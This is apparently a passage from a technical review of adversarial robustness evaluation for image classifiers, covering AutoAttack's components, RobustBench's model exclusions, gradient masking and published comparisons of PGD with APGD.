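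On the first three models, FAB and Square Attack together took about three quarters of the running time and broke one additional image. Random starts barely changed the final result on these models. On the fourth, Square Attack broke 96 images that the other attacks had not. Without it, the measured robust accuracy would have been 23.3% instead of 13.7%.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are not worth the computation on models that do not obscure their gradients. But evaluators often run the suite to find out whether a model does. As a compromise, they could first run Square Attack on a sample of the surviving images, which would take less computation. On the sparse ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 96 of the 233 surviving images, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

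The case against FAB is stronger, since it added no images on three models and only one on the fourth. But FAB runs third and is credited only with images that both APGD attacks missed, so this result shows that it was redundant on these models, not how strong it is alone. In 2020, FAB was the strongest single component on two other models, by Wang and Zhang, where the full suite's robust accuracy was 2.80 and 4.26 points lower than that of targeted DLR. The original evaluations had overstated both models' robust accuracy by at least 29 points, so FAB seems to have been most useful on the kind of model that most needs an independent test.

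### The "plus" and "rand" versions

The "plus" version runs everything in the standard version, adds untargeted APGD on DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each, and gives APGD on cross-entropy five restarts. Apart from random variation between runs, its score can't be higher than the standard version's.

The "rand" version is for models with a random component. It runs only untargeted APGD, once on cross-entropy and once on DLR, and averages 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness (a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT). It leaves out the standard suite's targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack.

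Omitting FAB makes sense because the images it returns lie on or very near the decision boundary, and a randomised model may still label them correctly. The case for omitting Square Attack is weaker. Croce and Hein tried a modified version on a randomised ensemble by Wang and colleagues, accepting a proposal only if it helped on average over 20 passes. The repeated passes made the attack so slow that they cut the run to 1,000 iterations. It left 78.61% of the images correctly classified, compared with 48.81% for APGD on cross-entropy, so omitting it would have made little difference there. But a randomised model can also have useless gradients, and "rand" includes no attack that works without gradients.

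In the 2020 paper, Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six randomised models, using slightly different sets of attacks from the current "rand" version. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. This shows that averaging gradients can expose an inflated claim, although the tests cover defences from only three research groups.

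### Warnings and excluded models

Since September 2021, the code has automatically checked for models that the standard version may not suit. Before the first attack, it uses one batch of images to check whether the model's outputs are random, whether they look like logits, whether the model runs extra optimisation while classifying, and whether it has enough classes for the targeted attacks.

After the last attack, the code runs another check and warns that the result may be unreliable if Square Attack has lowered robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the model by Xiao and colleagues, which in 2021 was the only entry on the RobustBench leaderboard to trigger it.

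A warning is a reason to test further, not proof that the defence is broken. On an MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues, Square Attack alone left 93.97% of the images correctly classified and the best gradient attack left 94.88%, a gap well above 0.2 points. But this model is the digit classifier from the first section, and its verified robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so its robustness is real. A weak defence can also produce no warning, because some defences defeat Square Attack as well as the gradient attacks.

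RobustBench avoids part of the problem by restricting which models it accepts. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round the input to a few levels, because gradient attacks cannot work on them and attacks without gradients are weaker. It also excludes models with random outputs, because their labels can change between runs, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, which makes computing gradients very difficult or slow. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a proof, often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They say they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for these models became available.

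AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard therefore applies only to a selected group of models. Evaluators cannot rely on that record when they run the standard version on a model from one of the excluded groups.

According to RobustBench's documentation from about 2022, the benchmark's maintainers run the full standard version of AutoAttack. They also invite others to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence, partly to discourage researchers from building defences that do well only against AutoAttack.

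Adding another attack to AutoAttack has made very little difference for some leading models. Gowal and colleagues tested their own models with a mixture of AutoAttack and another targeted attack, which gave figures 0.01 to 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack alone on four CIFAR-10 models.

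## Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. If an attack fails because the model is robust on an image, that failure is not masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that a gradient may be useless because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction.

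*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives an early example of the difference between masking and robustness. The attack computed adversarial examples on a substitute network, without using the defended model's gradients, and then tried them on the defended model. When the defender had trained on adversarial changes of 0.15, up to 71.25% of the attacker's images fooled the model. When the training changes were 0.3, the attack no longer worked. The paper concludes that training at 0.15 protected the model only against very small changes, which is masking, while training at 0.3 also protected it against larger ones.

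### Bad losses and bugs

An unsuitable loss or a bug in the attack can inflate robust accuracy just as masking does. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-ran the original evaluations of several defences on 100 images each, looked for the reason each attack had failed, and fixed the attack.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | Main fault | After repair |
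|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues | 67% | The loss fluctuates so much that the gradient misdirects the attack | 9% |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Rounding in the softmax removes the gradient | 1% |
| Ensemble diversity, by Pang and colleagues | 48% | Ten steps of PGD are too few | 0% |

Only the first defence clearly masks its gradients in a way that changing the loss cannot fix. APGD left 35% of the images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR, both far above 9%. On the distilled network, DLR lowered accuracy to zero without any other change to the attack, because the logits still had useful gradients. It is partly a matter of definition whether this counts as masking or a bad choice of loss, since the large logits are a property of the model but the rounding happens in the loss. The ensemble had neither problem, and 100 steps of PGD were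 enough to break it.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same rounding fault in classifiers that read marks on ballots. Two of the networks returned zero gradients, which the paper attributes to the limits of floating-point numbers and overcomes with a modified DLR loss.

Attacks can fail because of bugs in their code, which have nothing to do with the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last point of a run, even if the model classified that point correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, this bug discarded a valid adversarial example for 23% of the images, even though the gradients had led the attack to it.

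### Three forms

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, and distinguishes three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, the loss changes only when a pixel crosses from one level to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, and so can a differentiable operation if following its gradient does not raise the loss overall.

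Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying. Suppose the slope at some pixel is −1 in 60% of random draws and +4 in the other 40%. The average slope is +1, so the attack should increase the pixel's value. An attack that follows the sign of a single gradient decreases it 60% of the time. Averaging the gradient over many draws (EOT) recovers the right direction.

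Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output into the next pass. The gradient of the whole computation is the product of the passes' gradients. If each pass halves the gradient, 150 passes reduce a gradient of 1 to a number so small that single precision rounds it to zero. If each pass multiplies it by 1.5, it grows to more than 600 million after 50 passes. A slope that steep can hold only over a tiny distance, because the class probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

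Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were said to resist white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

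### A ripple on a rising loss

A smooth function can mislead a gradient attack as badly as a staircase can. In an invented example, an attacker can change one pixel by an amount d between −8 and 8, and the margin loss is

L(d) = d − 6 + 0.5 sin(2πd)

The classifier errs where L is positive, which is exactly where d is greater than 6. Overall the loss rises steadily, from −14 at one end of the range to 2 at the other. The ripple never shifts it by more than 0.5. But the slope is

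L′(d) = 1 + π cos(2πd)

and the ripple dominates it. On about 40% of the range, the slope is negative and points away from the error. The table shows four searches that start at d = 0. The first three are PGD. The last one ignores the slope, tries a move of 2.2 in each direction, and keeps a move only if the loss goes up.

| Search | Successive values of d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, … | never succeeds |
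| PGD, α = 2.2 | 2.2, 4.4, 2.2, 4.4, … | never succeeds |
| PGD, α = 16 | 8 | succeeds at step 1 |
| Comparing losses, moves of 2.2 | 2.2, 4.4, 6.6 | succeeds at the third move |

With α = 0.25, the attack oscillates around the first crest, and a shorter step would only settle closer to it. A step of 16 clears all the ripples at once, but like the short step, it uses only the local slope rather than the overall trend. It succeeds because the slope at d = 0 happens to be positive. If the ripple were shifted by half a wavelength, that slope would be negative, and the attack would jump to −8 and stay there. A fairly long step can also fail, as it does at α = 2.2. Still, if an image had thousands of pixels with ripples out of phase, one long step would move about 60% of them the right way, while short steps would leave each pixel near its starting value.

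Comparing losses works because the ripple can take back at most 1 from any gain. Every upward move longer than 1 therefore raises the loss, wherever it starts. An attacker can use the same fact to estimate a more useful slope from two loss values a distance s on either side of d:

[L(d + s) − L(d − s)] / 2s = 1 + cos(2πd) sin(2πs) / 2s

The estimated slope equals the misleading gradient for tiny s, but is positive everywhere for any s above 0.5. PGD with slopes estimated this way is called zero-order PGD.

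Averaging the true gradient over random nearby points also flattens the ripple. If the points have a standard deviation of σ wavelengths, the ripple's contribution to the slope is multiplied by exp(−2π²σ²), and a σ of 0.25 is enough to make the average slope positive everywhere. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), earlier attacks used such sampling against deterministic defences that mask gradients. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 points as part of their fix to the attack on the k-winners-take-all defence.

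Estimating gradients from loss values takes much more computation than backpropagation when an image has many pixels. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating each slope separately from two loss values would take 6,144 forward passes for a single step of the attack.

### A differentiable front end

Most of the defences above contain a component, such as rounding or randomness, that an evaluator could recognise as a problem. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe masking without such a component. They placed a small network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier, the backbone. The front end is DnCNN, an existing design for removing noise from images, made of convolution layers with a skip connection that carries the input past the layers and combines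 it with their output. Every part is differentiable, and designers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow.

The training recipe freezes the backbone, so that only the front end's weights can change, and trains the combined model on PGD examples. The learning rate is extremely small, around 10⁻⁶, and training lasts one epoch (one pass through the data) or less, whereas conventional adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens of epochs. Boytsov and colleagues applied the recipe to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with several types of backbone, and it masked the gradients every time. Clean accuracy hardly changed, because the trained front end returns nearly the same image it receives.

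The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 backbones trained non-adversarially, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. The bottom two rows are for ensembles that pick one of three models at random for each prediction and each gradient. The last column is for PGD using gradients from the backbone alone, a form of BPDA.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | PGD bypassing the front end |
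|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

AutoAttack's gradient attacks, APGD and targeted FAB, did better than PGD on the single model with a front end, but together they still left 75% of images correctly classified. On ImageNet, PGD left 68% correctly classified, while APGD and targeted FAB together left 28%.

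### Why the gradient attacks fail

The front end can be written as f(x) = x + r(x), where r is the small correction it makes. By the chain rule, every gradient that an attacker computes is multiplied by the slope of f, which is 1 plus the slope of r. A small correction can have a large slope. For a single pixel, r(x) = 0.001 sin(10,000x) never changes the value by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −10 and 10, which is often much larger than the 1. The attacker's gradient is then nearly useless, even though the backbone receives almost the same image.

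A steep correction would explain why the remedies in AutoAttack help so little, since APGD (with either loss) and FAB both take their directions from gradients that pass through the front end. It would also explain why ignoring the front end works so well. APGD's partial success fits the ripple example, in which long steps sometimes get past ripples that stop short ones.

Boytsov and colleagues did not map the loss surface closely enough to confirm that it has ripples, but they checked the gradients of models with a ResNet-152 backbone for numerical faults. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. The gradients were more extreme with a front end, by a factor of 10 to 100, which is consistent with a steep correction but doesn't prove there is one.

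The masking likely results from the training method. PGD generates the training examples, so the training loss falls whenever PGD fails, whether because the model has become robust or because its gradients have become useless. With a frozen backbone and tiny updates, making the gradients useless is probably much easier than making the model robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison between masking and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

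### Adding randomness

Square Attack and zero-order PGD use only the model's outputs, and they made the single model with a front end misclassify nearly every CIFAR-10 image. They were less reliable on ImageNet, where a vision transformer with a front end still correctly classified 21% of the images under Square Attack and 62% under zero-order PGD. Most of that remaining accuracy is not due to masking, since the figures without the front end were 18% and 60%.

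Randomness weakened both attacks much more. The score may change just because a different model answers the next query, so it doesn't reliably indicate which of Square Attack's changes helped. The ensemble without front ends isolates this effect. Its accuracy was 76% under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD, because the three models share an architecture and an adversarial example for one usually fools the others. With front ends added, the ensemble resists gradient attacks because of the masking and score-based attacks because of the randomness, but almost every image is still vulnerable.

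Boytsov and colleagues tested backbones that had undergone light adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255. They attacked these backbones at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, adding one attack at a time.

| Attacks so far | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gradient attacks and Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer attack, run separately | 15.2% | 18.2% |

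Boytsov and colleagues report that the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they used a modified version of the suite. They ran APGD on cross-entropy, then APGD on DLR with averaged gradients, and then Square Attack, without FAB. This matches neither the standard nor the "rand" version. The "rand" version, which omits Square Attack, would probably have given an accuracy close to 92.4%.

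The simple attack that lowered the figure to 18.2% removed the front ends, used APGD to build adversarial images for the bare backbones, and ran those images through the complete ensemble. Most of the images still worked because each front end passes on almost exactly what it receives. The attack was adaptive in that it used this knowledge of the design, although its search algorithm came from AutoAttack. The 18.2% figure is only an upper bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy.

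Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built an ensemble without front ends from three different architectures, again trained at 2/255. Plain PGD left 64% of the images correctly classified. AutoAttack left 29%, close to the 30% average when PGD attacked each member separately. The error of more than 70 points appeared only when masking and randomness were combined.

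### Masking in TRADES training

Standard adversarial training can also produce masking by accident. For example, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) attributes such failures to sharp, spurious curvature that training creates in the loss around each image, which misdirects one-step attacks. Training on many-step PGD examples was supposed to prevent this. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes models trained with PGD or TRADES as free of masking, on the grounds that simple PGD does about as well against them as AutoAttack.

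That holds for the published TRADES model on CIFAR-10, where the best plain PGD came within about two points of AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that it does not hold for every model trained this way. TRADES minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β × (largest change in the predicted probabilities within the budget)

and uses PGD to search for the largest change. If PGD misses it, the second term is too small and training can proceed as if the model were stable. Some training runs ended with far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. In one case, ten steps of PGD left 28.7% of the images correctly classified, and AutoAttack left 10.4%. The paper calls the phenomenon probabilistic, because it affects some runs and not others.

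Smaller batches, larger learning rates and lower values of β made masking more likely, as did a task with more classes. The effect of β makes sense, since a low value gives less weight to the robustness term. The loss surfaces of the affected models were rugged, and the paper also measured how far PGD was from converging. For a change δ with gradient g, this measure is

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)

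The measure is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached the edge that its gradient points to. A large value means that the attack has stopped where the gradient still predicts a large gain. In the ripple example, the measure alternates between 7.75 and 18.2 for the attack with α = 0.25. The paper recommends adding random noise to the training images when the measure passes a threshold. Some affected runs recovered without intervention later in training, so checkpoints from the same run can differ in whether they mask their gradients. Masking is therefore a property of a particular trained model, and a model can mask its gradients even if its training method has a good record.

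### What the usual signs can prove

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masking, and warn that the list may be incomplete. Each one shows that some attack is performing worse than it should. Researchers have often also taken the absence of all five as evidence that a defence is sound.

*One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* The ripple example shows this sign of gradient masking, since FGSM with a step of 8 succeeds and PGD with short steps fails. Shifting the ripple by half a wavelength makes both attacks fail, so the sign disappears, although the classifier still errs at d = 8. The sign may therefore be absent only because the first gradient was misleading too.

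One sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. This was obvious on Boytsov and colleagues' single models. On the lightly trained ensemble, however, Square Attack broke only eight of the 500 images after the gradient attacks had finished, so the model looked sound. A weak black-box result may therefore reflect randomness or too few queries rather than a sound model. The sign is not conclusive either, since Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on a digit classifier whose robustness is verified.

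*Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.* With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure is due to the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on ten images for each of six recently published defences, and the attack failed on at least one image for every model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The test shows that the attacks can get stuck, but not how far off the robust accuracy at 8/255 is. A result of 100% success is even less informative, because an attack that can erase the image may still miss a subtle change within the 8/255 limit.

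*Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.* Absence proves almost nothing here, because random trials are likely to miss rare failures.

*A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.* For the models with front ends, accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely. A less extreme model could mask its gradients and still show a steady decline in accuracy, and nobody knows in advance how steeply accuracy should fall for a new defence.

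*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds a comparison with transferred attacks, which should do worse than white-box attacks on the model itself. The outcome depends on the substitute and the perturbation budget. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One withstood attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed when the attack replaced them with an approximation. For another, which reconstructs more realistic images, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or a close second. But at a budget of 16/255, an approximation sometimes produced a stronger attack, which a test at a smaller budget alone would have missed.

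Some designers treat differentiability as a safeguard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a non-differentiable selection step with a differentiable one to avoid obfuscated gradients. This removes one known cause of masking, but a fully differentiable defense can still mask gradients, as the front end of Boytsov and colleagues did. On a CIFAR-10 model, the 2026 paper's module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD and by 3.0 under AutoAttack. That gap alone doesn't establish masking, because a margin-loss attack had already removed more than half of it.

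*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence can mask gradients and still pass all five tests on the checklist. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network, had done so in its original evaluation. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. With a budget of 4/255, it appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that even this may not catch every case.

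## Reported cases in which plain PGD wins

In several published results, PGD with a fixed step size lowers accuracy more than Auto-PGD does, by as much as 11 percentage points. Its wins over AutoAttack's combined score are far smaller. In the two described below, the margins are three images and one image out of 10,000.

### Six versions of PGD on 43 models

The full-test-set comparison of PGD with APGD on the Mądry and TRADES models was part of a larger comparison, in which Croce and Hein tested all 43 of their models trained for the l∞ norm. For each of the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, they used the same six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) and again gave every attack five runs of 100 iterations.

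They report that APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Their full results show that these counts include a few ties:

| Loss | APGD stronger | Tied | Some version of PGD stronger | Plain PGD stronger | Plain PGD stronger by over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Margin | 36 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
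| DLR | 34 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The comparison favours PGD because it takes the best of six PGD results for each model, which gives PGD six times as much computation. Of the six versions, the one with momentum and a step of ε/4 did best on average across all 43 models. Average robust accuracy was lower under APGD than under that version, by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR.

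Many of PGD's wins are too small to matter. With cross-entropy, five of the eleven wins are by less than 0.1 points, and two of those five are by a single image. No version of PGD beat APGD by more than 0.05 points on the six models trained for the l2 norm, with either cross-entropy or the margin loss.

### Where a step of 2ε won

Almost all of the large wins come from five CIFAR-10 models, and plain PGD with a step of 2ε won on all five. The models come from four papers, on feature scattering (Zhang and Wang), adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu), sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang) and bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang, with two models, A and B below). Three of the four papers share an author, so these are not five independent examples.

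The middle columns show how many points lower robust accuracy was under plain PGD than under APGD with the same loss. "Best PGD" is the lowest robust accuracy that any of the six versions reached with any of the three losses.

| Model | PGD's lead, cross-entropy | PGD's lead, margin | PGD's lead, DLR | Best PGD | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 4.72 | 3.06 | 2.39 | 46.57% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
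| Adversarial interpolation | 6.84 | 6.59 | 2.71 | 46.72% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 3.51 | 2.78 | 0.32 | 48.09% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, A | 2.23 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 38.23% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, B | 6.74 | 7.09 | 1.57 | 35.15% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

On these models, PGD beat one component of AutoAttack, APGD on cross-entropy. The standard suite doesn't run APGD on the margin loss or on the untargeted DLR loss. The full suite reduced accuracy to 8 to 14 points below the best PGD result. Targeted APGD, another component, beat PGD on its own by 4.6 to 12.2 points. It used nine runs to PGD's five, but it has the same schedule for halving the step size as the APGD runs that lost. Croce and Hein report no targeted PGD with a step of 2ε, so it is unknown whether the long step would have helped there too.

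With the usual step size of ε/4, plain PGD was weaker than APGD on all five models with all three loss functions, by 13 points in one case. But an evaluator could not safely switch to 2ε everywhere. With cross-entropy, plain PGD at 2ε beat APGD on seven of the 43 models, tied on one and lost on 35. It trailed APGD by the most on an ensemble by Pang and colleagues, where it left 17.23% of the images correctly classified, compared with 3.53% for APGD.

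Croce and Hein think that these defences probably make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient attacks. PGD with very long steps then works better because it acts as an "informed random search".

There is some evidence of gradient masking, since Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat AutoAttack's APGD with cross-entropy loss on three of the five models. But the gradients were still useful, because targeted APGD relies on them and was far stronger than Square Attack on all five models. Plain PGD with a step of 2ε also beat Square Attack on all five, even with cross-entropy. Untargeted losses seem to have hindered the attacks on these models much more than the gradients of the individual logits did.

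### How halving the step could hurt

APGD also starts with a step of 2ε but loses to PGD with the same step, possibly because of its step-size schedule. Suppose the loss surface is so rough that each long step is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, independently of the others. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD keeps its first step size only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. This has about a 0.8% chance of happening, so APGD almost always halves the step and returns to the point with the highest loss so far. On a masked model, that point may be far from any error. The same thing is likely to happen at the next checkpoint, and the search soon narrows to a small region with little evidence that it contains an error.

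PGD with a fixed step of 2ε keeps jumping across the whole permitted region. If each step of that length had a 2% chance of landing on an adversarial example and shorter steps had none, a run of 100 long steps would succeed 87% of the time, and a run that shortened its steps after the first 22 would succeed only 36% of the time. This exaggerates the difference, because a step of ε can still reach much of the region, but it shows how a step-shortening rule that works well on a smooth loss could waste most of a run on a rough one.

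### What the momentum results show

The published results allow a partial test of this explanation. PGD with momentum at a fixed step of 2ε uses the same update as APGD, but it never halves the step and never returns to the best point. If the halving schedule caused APGD's losses, momentum PGD should do about as well as plain PGD. Croce and Hein's figures for cross-entropy show otherwise:

| Model | Plain PGD, 2ε | Momentum PGD, 2ε | APGD | Share of the gap that appears without halving |
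|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 81% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% | 93% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% | 82% |
| Bilateral training, A | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% | 87% |
| Bilateral training, B | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% | 99% |

Adding momentum to plain PGD removed most of its lead over APGD, between 76% and 96% of it with the margin loss. Results varied more with DLR. On bilateral model A, momentum accounts for only 38% of the gap, and the remaining 1.53 points could be due to APGD's schedule. On the sensible adversarial learning model, APGD was slightly stronger than momentum PGD, so the schedule apparently did no harm.

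The arithmetic of the update suggests why momentum matters. Take a pixel whose gradient reverses at every step, as might happen on a rough loss surface. Plain PGD with a step of 2ε sends it from one edge of the permitted region to the other each time. With momentum, the pixel settles into a smaller swing between −3ε/7 and 3ε/7. In units of ε, a pixel at 3/7 that has just come from −3/7 and now heads for −1 moves to

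3/7 − 0.75 × 10/7 + 0.25 × 6/7 = −3/7

so it travels less than half as far as it would under plain PGD. Even before its first halving, then, APGD searches less widely than plain PGD with the same nominal step. It also spends less time at the corners of the region, where every pixel has changed by the full budget. Either difference could explain plain PGD's advantage on these models, and the results can't separate them.

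This is an inference from the tables. Momentum and step-size halving may weaken the attack in overlapping ways, in which case halving could do more harm in an attack without momentum. A direct test would be to run APGD on the five models with momentum switched off, and then with halving switched off, but Croce and Hein report neither run.

### Two models that complicate the explanation

The schedule can also help on a masked model. The classifier by Xiao and colleagues has a discontinuous output, which makes it the clearest example of masking in the group. As on the five models above, 2ε was the best fixed step for plain PGD. But APGD beat it with every loss:

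| Loss | Plain PGD, 2ε | Momentum PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.19% | 35.97% | 32.38% |
| Margin | 34.04% | 35.76% | 32.09% |
| DLR | 33.46% | 35.80% | 31.27% |

Momentum weakened the attack here too, but the schedule more than made up for it, lowering robust accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points compared with momentum PGD. Masking alone therefore does not determine whether the schedule helps or hurts. Perhaps the schedule helped here because the highest-loss points on this model really were close to errors, which made returning to them worthwhile.

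An MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues fits the original explanation better. With cross-entropy, all six versions of PGD left between 20.23% and 20.61% of the images correctly classified, while APGD left 23.83%. Neither momentum nor the choice of fixed step made much difference, so APGD's schedule is probably the main cause. Steps of ε/10 worked about as well as steps of 2ε, which suggests that returning to a misleading best point weakened APGD more than the shorter steps did.

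The starting point also mattered on this model. APGD left it with 30.50% accuracy from one start, nearly seven points more than from five. These differences would not have affected a careful evaluation, because every attack compared reduced the model's accuracy to zero with either the margin or the DLR loss.

### One image fewer than AutoAttack

In the same tables, PGD with momentum narrowly beats the whole suite on one model. On the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose large logits make cross-entropy attacks ineffective, AutoAttack left 40.22% of the 10,000 test images correctly classified. Croce and Hein's momentum PGD, with the margin loss and a step of ε/4, left 40.21%, a difference of one image. Plain PGD with the same loss and step left 40.28%, six images more than AutoAttack. APGD with the margin loss was the strongest of the four, at 40.05%.

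A different set of random starting points could easily reverse a one-image difference. It is also the only such result among the 18 combinations of PGD version and loss that they tried on each of the 43 models. (On the Taghanaki model, PGD and AutoAttack tied at zero.)

PGD's five runs of 100 iterations take 1,000 passes through the network for an image that survives, compared with about 9,700 for AutoAttack. Neither of AutoAttack's APGD attacks uses the margin loss, and the one that uses cross-entropy achieved almost nothing on this model. PGD with a suitable loss could therefore match four attacks that were not all suited to the model, with far less computation.

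### Qin and colleagues: 180 restarts

The best-known win over AutoAttack is on the CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, the only model in Croce and Hein's results whose previously reported robust accuracy was lower than AutoAttack's. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images if both figures cover the full test set.

Qin and colleagues ran their attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient steps for every image that survived. That takes 72,000 passes through the network, more than seven times as many as AutoAttack requires. For the roughly 5,300 surviving images, the total is about 190 million gradient steps.

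With an ordinary number of restarts, PGD did worse than AutoAttack on this model. Its best result in the 43-model comparison, from five runs of 100 iterations, was an accuracy of 55.10%, which left 226 more images correctly classified than AutoAttack did. The extra restarts may not explain the whole difference between 55.10% and 52.81%, because Qin and colleagues used a variant of PGD. For example, the 180 restarts could have been split into 20 targeted at each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and targeted attacks tend to be stronger than untargeted ones. Croce and Hein don't describe how the restarts were divided.

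On this model, targeted APGD alone reduced robust accuracy to 52.85%, and AutoAttack's other three attacks together fooled the model on only one more image. PGD and AutoAttack reached almost the same figure with very different amounts of computation, which makes both results more credible as estimates, although both attacks could have missed the same vulnerable images.

PGD could have broken more than three images that AutoAttack missed, because the totals give only the net difference. If PGD broke 50 images that AutoAttack missed and missed 47 that AutoAttack broke, the net difference would still be three, but combining the two attacks would lower robust accuracy to 52.34%.

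### Seven CIFAR models in 2025

The largest reported wins come from Doldo and colleagues, who compared PGD with AutoAttack's implementation of APGD on three CIFAR-10 and four CIFAR-100 models. They conclude that PGD alone is often the more powerful attack. All the attacks they compared maximised cross-entropy with ε = 8/255. Their PGD started from the unaltered image and took up to 500 steps of fixed size ε/4, stopping early if it began to cycle. A variant with jumps used the steps saved by stopping early for random restarts.

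| Dataset | Model | PGD | PGD with jumps | APGD | Lead of PGD without jumps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon and colleagues | 62.02% | 61.92% | 69.35% | 7.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 58.78% | 70.09% | 11.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 59.34% | 58.38% | −1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing, EDM | 45.02% | 45.03% | 56.48% | 11.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing, TRADES | 40.30% | 40.33% | 51.01% | 10.71 |
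| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 47.85% | 48.41% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.68% | 38.46% | −0.47 |

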